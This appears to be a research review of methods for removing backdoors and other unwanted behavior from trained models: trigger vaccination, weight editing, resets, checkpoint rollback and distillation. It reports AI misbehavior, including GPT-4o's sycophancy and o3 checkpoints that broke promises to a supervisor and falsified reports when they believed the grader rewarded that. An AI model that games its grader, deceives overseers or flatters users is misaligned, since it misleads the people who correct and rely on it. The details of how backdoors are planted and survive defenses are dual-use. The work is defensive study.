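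To remove an unknown backdoor, the defender first trains the model to obey harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger of their choice, and then trains it to refuse those same requests. If the unknown backdoor relies on the same internal change as the dummy trigger, the second step should disable both. Each step used only about 200 examples with the dummy trigger.

On Llama-3.1-8B it worked well against three unknown triggers:

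| Unknown trigger | Untreated | Fine-tuning on refusals | Half of the LoRA weights set to zero | Dummy backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 75% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 92% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 71% | 2% |

The percentages are attack success rates, measured here as the share of 99 harmful requests that the model did not refuse. A defense that made the model refuse more would also score well on this measure, but the column for fine-tuning on refusals suggests that increased refusal isn't the whole explanation. Scores for general helpfulness rose slightly for Llama and fell by about 10 to 13 percent for Mistral, a model of similar size. The method also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

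The defender has to know what the backdoor is for. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that produced insults, removing it barely affected an unknown backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. They suggest planting several dummies with different goals, which would take more work and might harm the model. An attacker who expects this defense could also try to build a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

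### Editing out a backdoor direction

If the defender knows the trigger, there may be no need for training at all. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* introduces a method called NEEDLE that edits the weights with a formula. It first compares the average activations for responses with and without the trigger. The difference between the two, after some cleaning up, gives the backdoor direction *b*. In its simplest form, with *b* scaled to length 1, the edit to a weight matrix W is:

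new W = W − b (b<sup>T</sup> W)

The term in brackets is the part of the matrix's output that points along *b*, so the new matrix can no longer produce any output in that direction. NEEDLE applies this kind of edit to the middle and later layers. Like a reset, it changes the weights deliberately, but it erases one direction per layer and needs no repair training.

The backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and in one test, erasing it with the simple form of the method raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. The full method protects four refusal directions at each layer and corrects for drift as it goes, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

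The researchers compared NEEDLE with four defenses on two models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with four billion weights each. Each figure is an average over six backdoors, two each for insults, refusals of harmless requests and secret keys in code.

| Defense | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Change in capability, Gemma | Change in capability, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
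| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | | |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69% | 65% | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in clean examples | 29% | 30% | +0.7% | +1.9% |
| CROW | 5% | 63% | −14.8% | −4.5% |
| BD-VAX | 38% | 28% | +1.6% | +3.9% |
| NEEDLE | 2% | 5% | −0.5% | −0.7% |

CROW fine-tunes a model with an added penalty that keeps the activations of neighboring layers similar. BD-VAX trains six pairs of clean and backdoored copies to find suspicious parts of the network, suppresses 35 percent of the units in certain layers, and then fine-tunes the model.

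The table is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it looks, because the clean fine-tuning used only 100 examples, far fewer than in the Llama replication. It still largely removed the insults, leaving attack success rates between 0 and 23 percent, but it had little effect on the refusals or the secret keys.

Fine-tuning with the known trigger cut the insults and refusals to 1 percent or less, but the secret keys still appeared 84 to 92 percent of the time. This is probably because the training examples were general requests, while the secret-key backdoor appears only when the prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code. The model already behaved properly on most of the examples, so there was nothing to correct. Even when the trigger is known, the training data needs to include prompts that set off the unwanted behavior.

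NEEDLE also worked on a Gemma model with 12 billion weights and on two models whose backdoors had been planted by updating every weight, leaving attack success rates of 0.5 to 5 percent. It did worst on backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, where the attack success rate on Qwen remained as high as 15.5 percent, because the direction it is meant to erase is so close to the ones it protects. It is still unknown whether the backdoors would return under further training.

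### The missing comparison with a reset

None of these experiments includes a plain weight reset followed by repair training among its main comparisons. The closest test in Iwahana and colleagues' work set some weights to zero, which left attack success rates of 71 to 92 percent. This is a poor test of resetting because it removed only the smallest LoRA weights, which probably mattered least. These made up only about 0.15 percent of the model's weights, and no repair training followed.

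BD-VAX comes closer, because it suppresses selected parts of the network and then repairs the model. In the NEEDLE comparison, it left far fewer backdoors working than clean fine-tuning, with no loss of capability. On the secret keys in Gemma, for example, it reduced the attack success rate to 30 and 13 percent, while clean fine-tuning left it at 98 and 95 percent. This is modest support for damaging weights first. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because BD-VAX repaired the model with 200 examples instead of 100 and also used copies with other backdoors to work out which parts to suppress.

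Most of these successes also involve backdoors planted with LoRA, which seem to be easier to remove. In the Llama replication, training on helpful answers easily removed the backdoors from three models that other people had made, at least one of them with LoRA. A follow-up that tested fifteen backdoors on Llama 8B also found that those planted by updating every weight were much harder to remove than those planted with LoRA. An attacker with enough computing power would presumably update every weight.

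### The cost of another model's answers

Continued fine-tuning is supposed to avoid the damage a reset causes, but the researchers who ran the Llama replication reported "a fairly substantial amount of capability degradation". They blamed this on using answers from a different family of models. They expected further training to restore most of the lost ability without restoring the backdoor, but the backdoor's return after pirate training gives some reason to doubt this.

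*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* (2026) studies this loss of capability in isolation. The researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' answers to everyday requests (off-model SFT), then gave them 200 problems from each of four tests. Scores on MMLU and instruction following mostly stayed steady. Scores on MATH-500 and olympiad problems sometimes fell a lot, depending on the pair of models, with larger drops on harder problems.

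Qwen models also got worse at math after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger, so a weak teacher is not the whole explanation. When the researchers labeled half the examples as mode A and half as mode B, with the other model's style only in mode B, the damage appeared only in mode B, so the training had not simply added noise to the weights. They concluded that the training pushes a model into a style of reasoning that it isn't good at. For instance, Qwen stopped laying out its math in its usual format after learning from a small Llama model that rarely uses that format.

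If so, the ability is suppressed rather than lost. A small amount of training on everyday answers the model had written before the treatment usually restored its math scores, even though those answers were unrelated to the tests. After full fine-tuning, Qwen recovered completely, while Llama 70B remained somewhat impaired.

A little fine-tuning restored the math ability because the weights behind it were still there. A backdoor can come back for the same reason, so fine-tuning may not remove unwanted behavior completely. A useful method has to restore the ability without also restoring the backdoor.

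In a follow-up, researchers looked for such a method using a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the same fifteen backdoors and answers from Llama 8B. The best trade-off came from fine-tuning first on Llama's answers and then briefly on answers the backdoored model had written to prompts without the trigger. The math scores often recovered while the backdoors mostly stayed inactive, and the best results came after only ten steps, or 320 examples. Mixing the two kinds of answers from the start, with a label to separate them, did worse than making no modification.

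It is unclear why the backdoors stayed inactive here but returned when the Llama models stopped talking like pirates. The models were different, and the second round of training was very short. The method also relies on text written by the backdoored model, and an attacker who expected this could try to make that text reintroduce the backdoor.

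## The case for going back to an earlier checkpoint

Resetting and continued fine-tuning both start from weights that already contain the unwanted behavior. If the behavior arose partway through training, an older set of weights exists that never contained it. A developer who returns to those weights doesn't have to locate the behavior, erase it, or worry that it is merely suppressed.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint only works if the developer saved one before the behavior began and knows roughly when that was. Unless they are willing to lose everything the model learned afterwards, they also need a way to redo the later training without whatever caused the behavior. This is usually the hard part, because a backdoor may come from a few hundred poisoned examples that nobody has identified, and a habit like flattery may come from the same rewards that make the model pleasant to use.

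### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it still had the previous version and knew that the update had introduced the problem. For each update, OpenAI runs new post-training, tests many small changes separately, and then combines them into one model. This update's changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

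The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong. To reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt late that night (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began the rollback, which took about a day.

The rollback was fast, and most of the delay came from noticing the problem. OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

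Restoring the earlier version did not cure sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but neither of its two accounts gives a measurement of how sycophantic it was, and people at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. OpenAI listed further work, such as changing its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The rollback also discarded any improvements from the update. Neither account describes a corrected version of the same training, so the episode is good evidence for rollback as an emergency measure but provides little evidence about redoing the lost training.

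### Rewinding to delete data

Redoing the training is simplest when the cause is a known set of training examples. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, worked out a method for this case, mainly with people in mind who ask a company to delete their data:

1. Train for T steps on all the data, and save a checkpoint K steps before the end.
2. When a deletion request arrives, load the checkpoint and train for K steps on the remaining data only.
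3. Add random noise to the final weights.

The model has been learning from the unwanted data since the first step, so rewinding to an earlier checkpoint removes only part of the data's influence, and the noise has to mask the rest.

In return, the method comes with a mathematical guarantee. It compares the rewound model with one trained from scratch on the remaining data, with noise added to both. For every set S of possible final weights,

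P(rewound weights in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P(retrained weights in S) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean that the two are harder to tell apart. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, for example, an outcome that has a 10 percent chance after full retraining can have at most a 28 percent chance after rewinding.

Because the guarantee covers the weights themselves, it also covers anything someone later does with them, including a relearning test. If a behavior came only from the deleted examples, the guarantee limits how much more likely it is to return quickly than in a model that never saw them.

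The difficulty is how much noise this takes. When the deleted share of the data is small, the noise is proportional to that share and to

(1 + ηL)<sup>T</sup> − (1 + ηL)<sup>K</sup>

where η is the learning rate and L limits how sharply the gradient can change as the weights move. The powers appear because two training runs that start to differ can drift apart exponentially in a neural network. Suppose ηL is 0.01 and training took 1,000 steps. Redoing the last 740 steps then reduces the required noise by only about 8 percent, and reducing it by 90 percent means redoing about 990. At that point the developer might as well start over. The formula describes the worst case, and real training runs probably drift apart less, but then the guarantee isn't what protects the developer.

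The proof also assumes that gradients never exceed a fixed size, that the learning rate is small, and that every step uses the whole dataset. Real training uses small random batches. *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) extends the guarantee to random batches, but in the simplest case this multiplies the noise by about 1/δ, which is 100 when δ is 0.01.

Their experiments used two small classifiers. One predicted from intake data whether a patient would stay in the hospital for more than a week, and the other classified photos of 100 celebrities as male or female. In each case they deleted a few people, who accounted for 1 to 2 percent of the data. These are the results for the photos:

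| | Score on deleted people | Score on test photos | Success of an attack that looks for deleted data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.999 | 0.984 | |
| Continued fine-tuning | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.850 |
| Rewinding, 74% of training redone, with noise | 0.900 | 0.953 | 0.721 |
| Full retraining | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.810 |

On all three measures, a perfect score is 1 and guessing would score 0.5. Continued fine-tuning on the remaining photos barely changed the scores. Rewinding changed them a lot, but the rewound model scored lower on the deleted people than a model that had never seen them, which can't be a sign of better forgetting. The noise probably made the classifier worse in general, since its score on the test photos also fell. For the hospital data, the differences between methods were too small to mean much.

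The later experiments leave out the noise and give both methods the same number of steps. On the hospital data, rewinding moved the weights toward those of the retrained model. Continued training moved them away from both the original and the retrained model, and performance on the deleted patients improved. On the photos, continued training barely moved from its starting point, as expected from the argument about gradients. Rewinding lowered performance on the deleted people but didn't bring the weights noticeably closer to those of the retrained model.

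Mu and Klabjan proved that continued training works when the error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, and in that case its guarantees are even tighter than those for rewinding. They could not prove that it works without this condition, which neural networks don't meet. This favors rewinding over continued training, though only for small classifiers and for data that the developer can identify.

Mu and Klabjan show how to reconstruct a missing checkpoint by running the training backwards, solving at each step for the weights that would have led to the current ones. The method needs the original dataset and assumes that every training step used all of it, so it would hardly work for a large language model.

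### Mixing in the pretrained weights

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can't return it to an earlier checkpoint, because they have neither the checkpoints nor the training data. But they can often download the pretrained model it came from. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used that model to partially roll back the fine-tuned one, returning a random selection of weights to their pretrained values and keeping the others. This is a masked reset that uses pretrained values instead of new random ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the resulting model on a small set of clean examples, often only 64.

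Zhang and colleagues treated word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, separately. An attacker can hide a backdoor in the embedding of a rare trigger word, and 64 clean sentences are unlikely to contain that word. The researchers therefore looked for words whose embeddings had changed suspiciously much given how common the words are, and reset the embeddings of the top 200 to their pretrained values.

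They tested the method on BERT, an early Google language model that is tiny by current standards. Attackers had fine-tuned it to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, with a backdoor triggered by a word or sentence. The figures are averages over seven attacks, except for the row on full rollback:

| | SST-2 | IMDB | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy, backdoored model | 91.7% | 93.3% | 95.5% |
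| Clean accuracy, Fine-mixing | 89.5% | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| Clean accuracy, full rollback and 64 examples | 76.1% | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Attack success, continued fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, selected weights set to zero, then fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Attack success, Fine-mixing | 16.6% | 17.9% | 12.0% |

The remaining attack success is less worrying than it looks, because a clean classifier that misjudges one review in ten would also sometimes give the answer the attacker wants.

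The table comes close to directly comparing a reset with a rollback. Zhang and colleagues required every method to keep clean accuracy above a threshold, such as 89 percent on SST-2. Setting weights to zero destroys useful information, so a defender can't zero many before accuracy falls below the threshold. The defender can replace far more weights with pretrained ones, because those are useful in themselves. In one SST-2 case, the best results came from keeping only about 20 percent of the backdoored weights.

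Part of Fine-mixing's advantage over zeroing came from its treatment of embeddings. Adding that step to zeroing lowered the average attack success rate on SST-2 from 100 to 62 percent, but Fine-mixing averaged about 25 percent even without it. Zeroing chose weights by size, while Fine-mixing chose them at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to prepare. Against an attack designed to evade the embedding step, the random version left a success rate of 22 percent on SST-2, compared with 59 percent for a version that kept the most changed weights.

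Fine-mixing did worse on harder tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing or whether a sentence answers a question. With 64 clean examples, one type of backdoor still worked 89 percent of the time on the first task and 86 percent on the second, even though Zhang and colleagues let accuracy fall by about 10 points. In such cases, they found no mixture that was both accurate and free of the backdoor.

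With 512 examples, the attack success rates fell to 38 and 22 percent, and accuracy was about 80 percent on both tasks. But training the pretrained model on the same examples gave accuracies of 77 and 75 percent without using any backdoored weights. Partial rollback is most valuable when clean data are very scarce, and a defender with more data may do better to start again from the pretrained model.

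The defender has to trust the pretrained weights. Zhang and colleagues assumed that weights from the official source were clean, and mixing them in would not remove a backdoor they already contained. Their main tests also don't include relearning, so the weights they kept could still hold part of the backdoor.

### Carrying abilities back to the base model

A developer who suspects that reinforcement learning has made a model untrustworthy could return to the base model, but would lose the abilities that the reinforcement learning produced. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a way to keep those abilities. The developer has the suspect model produce many worked solutions, selects the acceptable ones, and trains the base model to imitate them. This takes much less compute than repeating the reinforcement learning.

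The hope is based on the developer's control over the examples. Suppose a model learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how its work is scored, and this habit grew into a general tendency to deceive its developers. Removing every reward hack from the original training may be impractical, because so many attempts contain some cheating and the model still learns useful things from them. Reinforcement learning would also train the model to find hacks that a filter misses.

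Once the capable model exists, neither problem is as serious. The developer can choose tasks on which the model doesn't cheat, or fine-tune it to stop cheating on the chosen tasks, and then filter out any cheating that remains. Fine-tuning might only suppress the deeper problem in the old model, but the new model starts from different weights and is trained only on the selected solutions.

Redwood Research assumes that the base model is not coherently misaligned, meaning that it doesn't consistently pursue goals its developers would reject. It considers this a good assumption for base models not much more powerful than today's, but the assumption becomes less safe as pretraining produces more capable models. The assumption fails for harmful knowledge, which comes from pretraining.

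The proposal could also fail even if the base model is fine. Some solutions might contain sabotage too subtle for the filter to catch. Even harmless solutions might contain enough information about the old model that training on them recreates something like it. The misalignment might also have come from something other than bad examples. For instance, training a capable model might tend to produce a schemer whatever the data. Redwood Research calls such techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and reports no experiments on them.

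Two projects have used nearly the same procedure for other reasons. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report from June 2026, describes a reasoning model with about a trillion weights. During the model's reinforcement learning, Microsoft repeatedly collected its solutions, fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint on them, and resumed reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. The earlier checkpoint had been through pretraining and some extra training on subjects like math and code, but no reinforcement learning.

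Microsoft did this partly because training runs sometimes collapsed. The software that generated solutions and the software that updated the weights gave slightly different numbers, and the small errors accumulated. Going back to a checkpoint from shortly before the collapse often didn't help, because the weights were already damaged many steps earlier. Starting from a checkpoint that had never been through reinforcement learning worked, and about a million solutions were enough to match the old model's performance.

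Solutions from very early in the run made the new model noticeably worse. Taking them all from the last checkpoint also gave weaker results once reinforcement learning resumed, possibly because they were too similar. But leaving out solutions with wrong answers made little difference, and the runs produced far more than a million correct ones. This is encouraging for Redwood's proposal, since a developer could apparently discard a lot of material without losing ability. However, the new model could forget how to handle long texts unless Microsoft mixed in some of the earlier training data.

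BFS-Prover-V2, a system that proves mathematical theorems, also goes back to its base model when a round of training yields a very large amount of new data or when performance stops improving, according to *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL* (2025). In the second case, the researchers first reduce the collected proofs to a carefully chosen set. They want the prover to start exploring new kinds of proof again.

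Both projects show that returning to an earlier model and carrying abilities forward as text is practical, in Microsoft's case at very large scale. They are weak evidence that this removes unwanted behavior. Accumulated numerical errors are in the weights, not in the text of a correct solution, so a fresh model trained on the text doesn't inherit them. But reward hacking does appear in the text, so the fresh model may learn it along with the abilities. Microsoft AI mentions that developers can filter out solutions that show reward hacking, but it lists no findings on whether filtering removes the habit.

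### A trait with no clear starting point

Microsoft's experience with collapsed runs suggests that a problem can be in the weights well before anyone sees it. When a behavior grows slowly, it is even harder to tell when it began. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tracked such a behavior across four checkpoints of a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

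They studied reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. Ordinary tests can't easily detect reward-seeking because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers intend.

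Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it couldn't finish without a certain tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

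| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on what it believed about the grader. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

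In the second row of the table, the late checkpoint keeps its promise more often than the early one when the model believes that the grader rewards honesty, as it might in an obvious honesty test. To a developer who used only that test to choose a checkpoint, the late one would look better, even though its honesty depends much more on who it thinks is grading.

The early checkpoint also showed unwanted behavior. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned openly about graders in around 30 percent of transcripts and acted to satisfy the grader in about 40 percent. Going back from the late checkpoint to the early one would therefore do little to reduce reward-seeking in these tests, though it would greatly reduce promise-breaking in the test for that behavior. A developer who wanted to be safe would have to go back further, possibly to before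 the reinforcement learning, and would give up more of the model's ability the further back they went.

Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is the main cause of the trait, because paying attention to the grader earns a higher score in almost any task. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. On one coding choice, it shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. If reinforcement learning is the main cause, a developer who returns to an early checkpoint and repeats the same training will probably get the same trait again.

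*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, not only after the model is in use. With regular audits, a developer would at least know how far back to go. The audits take a lot of compute, since the tests of coding preferences alone required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

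## How well resets remove backdoors

Removing backdoors is the best-tested use of resets, but most of the tests used small image classifiers, in papers from 2022 to 2024. Recent experiments on language models that write text, such as the Llama replication, included no plain reset in their main comparisons. A 2025 method resets a language model's word embeddings, but it was tested only on sorting texts into categories. The figures below are therefore a weak guide to what a reset would do to a chatbot.

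### Resetting only the output layer

Min and colleagues ran the clearest test, because their treatments differed in little besides the reset. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photos in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs, and a network with about 11 million weights. To plant a backdoor, they poisoned 1 or 0.5 percent of the photos. They tried four triggers:

- a small checkerboard patch in the corner
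- a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole photo
- an invisible pattern that differs from photo to photo
- a pattern added only to photos that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, so that no label looks wrong

The defender had a small set of clean photos. These are the averages over the four triggers and two poisoning rates:

| Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
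| None | 90% | 94.7% |
| Retrain the output layer only | 91% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 74% | 92.6% |
| Reset the output layer, then train the whole network | 53% | 93.6% |
| Reset the output layer, freeze it, train the rest | 15% | 91.8% |

Resetting the output layer before training lowered attack success by 22 percentage points compared with plain fine-tuning, and made the classifier slightly more accurate on ordinary photos. Low learning rates in plain fine-tuning do not explain the difference, since the rates tried were at least as high as those used after the resets.

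Freezing the new output layer helped much more, but it lowered accuracy by about 2 points. When the output layer is trained too, it soon adapts to the features that the earlier layers already produce, so training changes those layers little.

Results varied widely around these averages. With the checkerboard patch, resetting the output layer and training everything left an attack success rate of 17 percent when 1 percent of the photos were poisoned, but 79 percent when 0.5 percent were. Freezing the reset layer brought both rates below 8 percent. The fourth trigger was much harder to remove. With 1 percent of the photos poisoned, it worked 90 percent of the time after the ordinary reset and 65 percent of the time when the reset layer was frozen.

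### Why rare poison is harder to remove

Min and colleagues found that a backdoor learned from fewer poisoned examples was harder to remove. Retraining only the output layer brought attack success below 5 percent when they had poisoned at least 10 percent of the photos, but had no effect when they had poisoned 1 percent.

They explain this by looking at the features, the numbers that the last hidden layer passes to the output layer. They drew two-dimensional maps in which photos with similar features lie close together. Photos with the trigger formed a separate cluster in the heavily poisoned network, but lay among the clean photos of the attacker's chosen class in the lightly poisoned one.

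Suppose that class is airplanes, and the network is given a photo of a frog with the trigger. If the frog's features are the same as an airplane's, any output layer that classifies airplanes correctly will also classify the frog as an airplane. Retraining or resetting that layer can't fix this unless the earlier layers stop giving the frog an airplane's features. If the frog's features instead fall in a separate cluster, nothing in the clean photos trains a new output layer to connect that cluster with airplanes.

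Such maps can distort distances, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the results in the table. Retraining the output layer failed completely, and the treatment that forced the most change on the earlier layers worked best. After that treatment, the photos with the trigger were clearly separate from the airplanes on the map.

This matters because a real attacker would probably poison as little data as possible to avoid detection. Many defenses, including most of those described below, performed best in tests where 10 percent of the data was poisoned.

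### Pushing the output layer away from its old weights

A frozen random output layer is a crude tool, since it can never adapt to the task. In Feature Shift Tuning, Min and colleagues reset the output layer and let it train, but penalize it for returning to its old weights. The training minimizes

classification error + α · (w · w<sub>old</sub>)

where w stands for the output layer's current weights, w<sub>old</sub> for its weights in the backdoored model, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The dot multiplies the two lists of weights entry by entry and adds up the results. The method also keeps the length of w equal to the length of w<sub>old</sub>. The product then depends only on the angle between the two:

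w · w<sub>old</sub> = (length of w<sub>old</sub>)² · cos(angle)

If a layer returned to its old weights, its angle to them would be 0 and its penalty would be the largest possible. A freshly randomized layer is at nearly a right angle to the old one, so its penalty is close to zero. Training can lower the total further by turning the layer past a right angle, toward the opposite of its old direction. The fixed length is necessary because training could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily negative by making the weights larger.

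The earlier layers then have to produce features that suit an output layer very different from the old one. Pushing the backdoor's features away from the clean ones would be more direct, but the defender would need to know the trigger to see the backdoor's features, so the old output weights serve as a stand-in for them.

Min and colleagues tested this on three sets of images, with more triggers and poisoning rates of up to 5 percent:

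| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, untreated | 88% | 82% | 95% |
| Attack success, output layer reset | 44% | 67% | 2% |
| Attack success, output layer reset and frozen | 12% | 44% | 0% |
| Attack success, Feature Shift Tuning | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Clean accuracy, untreated | 94.1% | 97.4% | 85.2% |
| Clean accuracy, output layer reset | 93.4% | 97.3% | 80.4% |
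| Clean accuracy, output layer reset and frozen | 91.5% | 95.2% | 71.5% |
| Clean accuracy, Feature Shift Tuning | 93.1% | 96.2% | 79.7% |

The simple resets are unreliable. On traffic signs with the faint overlay as the trigger, even the frozen version left attack success rates of 82 to 96 percent. Feature Shift Tuning worked on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it needed 10 passes through the clean photos, compared with 100 for the simple resets. It also kept the average attack success rate below 2 percent with only 50 clean photos.

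The Tiny-ImageNet result is the most relevant to language models because that network was a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the much larger dataset that Tiny-ImageNet is drawn from, and it learned the backdoor during a short fine-tuning run. A plain reset of the output layer was almost enough to remove the backdoor. But the network must have received a new output layer for this task, so the reset discarded nothing from pretraining. A language model's output layer normally comes from pretraining, so resetting it would probably do much more harm.

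In another network, the part that turns features into an answer has several layers. Applying Feature Shift Tuning to only the last layer failed, but applying it to all of them worked. So even with this method, the defender has to choose correctly how many layers to apply it to.

### Finding and zeroing the suspect weights

Lin and colleagues look for the backdoor throughout the network. Their method, Two-Stage Backdoor Defense, needs no knowledge of the trigger. They first train a copy of the network to fail on clean images, stopping once it gets no more than 10 percent of them right, which on CIFAR-10 is as bad as guessing. They then select the 15 percent of neurons whose weights changed most and, in the original network, zero the 70 percent of those neurons' weights that changed most. This would zero about a tenth of the network if every neuron had the same number of weights. Finally, they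 retrain the network on the clean images, with a penalty on large gradients.

Lin and colleagues checked whether training a network to fail on clean images reveals its backdoor neurons. They trained another copy to forget the triggered images, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the trigger, and found that largely the same neurons changed most in both cases. The researchers suggest that backdoor neurons can overpower the rest of the network, so strengthening them is an easy way to make it fail. Consistent with this, the neurons that changed most in the layer they examined responded more strongly to images with the trigger.

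The gradient penalty is based on another observation, that neurons in a backdoored network tend to have larger gradients than those in a clean one. Penalizing large gradients should keep retraining from restoring the backdoor. Calculating this penalty exactly would be slow, so the method approximates it by combining the gradient at the current weights with the gradient a small step away.

They tested each stage on CIFAR-10, with 10 percent of the training images poisoned and clean images equal to 5 percent of the dataset. The table gives attack success rates for four triggers:

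| Trigger | Fine-tuning only | Zeroing only | Zeroing, then plain retraining | Zeroing, then retraining with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner patch | 1.5% | 0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Faint overlay | 96.1% | 0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 78.4% | 0% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Invisible pattern | 74.8% | 0% | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Zeroing stopped the backdoor completely but left clean accuracy at 81 to 83 percent. Retraining raised accuracy to about 91 percent but brought a little of the backdoor back, less with the penalty than without it. Zeroing was responsible for most of the removal, since even after retraining without the penalty, the last three triggers worked less than 8 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent or more after fine-tuning alone.

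Choosing individual weights also limited the loss of accuracy. An earlier version of the method, which zeroed every weight in the selected neurons, reduced accuracy to between 70 and 76 percent before retraining.

Across all eight triggers tested, resetting left an average attack success rate of 2.2 percent, compared with 35 percent for fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7 percent for resetting and 92.1 percent for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning's results varied widely by trigger. It left attack success at 6 percent or less on four triggers, so a reset was hardly necessary for those. It left attack success at 17 percent on a fifth trigger and failed almost completely on the other three.

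The comparison may also be unfair to fine-tuning. Min and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning worked against the same faint overlay when 10 percent of the photos were poisoned. Lin and colleagues had more clean images, but found that fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 96 percent. The two groups used slightly different networks and training settings, and Min's group tried higher learning rates. Fine-tuning with better settings would probably have closed part of the gap.

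The learning rate mattered after the reset too:

| Learning rate in retraining | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 79.4% |
| 0.01 (their choice) | 2.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.001 | 7.1% | 92.5% |
| 0.0001 | 15.4% | 91.8% |

At the lowest rate, the low-frequency trigger still worked 37 percent of the time, probably because gentle retraining barely changes the weights that weren't reset, including any that hold part of the backdoor. If so, zeroing removes only part of the backdoor, and retraining has to remove the rest. A developer who retrains a language model gently to protect its abilities could have the same problem.

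The method worked less well when only 1 percent of the images were poisoned. Lin and colleagues suspect that with so few poisoned images, backdoor neurons stand out less when the copy learns to fail. This limitation is serious because fine-tuning fails at such low poisoning rates, so that is where a defender most needs a better method.

On a larger network, a vision transformer, the treatment cut attack success from 92 to 4 percent with one trigger and from 81 to 2 percent with another, but clean accuracy dropped by more than 5 points with the first. The treatment did little harm to small classifiers that had no backdoor, which is useful because a defender often only suspects that a model has one.

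### Random resets throughout the network

The weights to reset may not need to be chosen carefully. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) chose them at random. They copied a backdoored classifier and randomized 1 percent of the weights in the earliest layers, rising to 27 percent in the last large blocks. This was about 20 percent of the whole network, because the later layers are bigger. They then trained the damaged copy to reproduce the original's outputs on 2,500 clean, unlabeled images.

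Without the reset, this method would change nothing, because the copy would already match the original perfectly. Training would have no error to reduce, and the backdoor would stay. After the reset, the copy has to relearn, and it relearns only what the original does on clean images.

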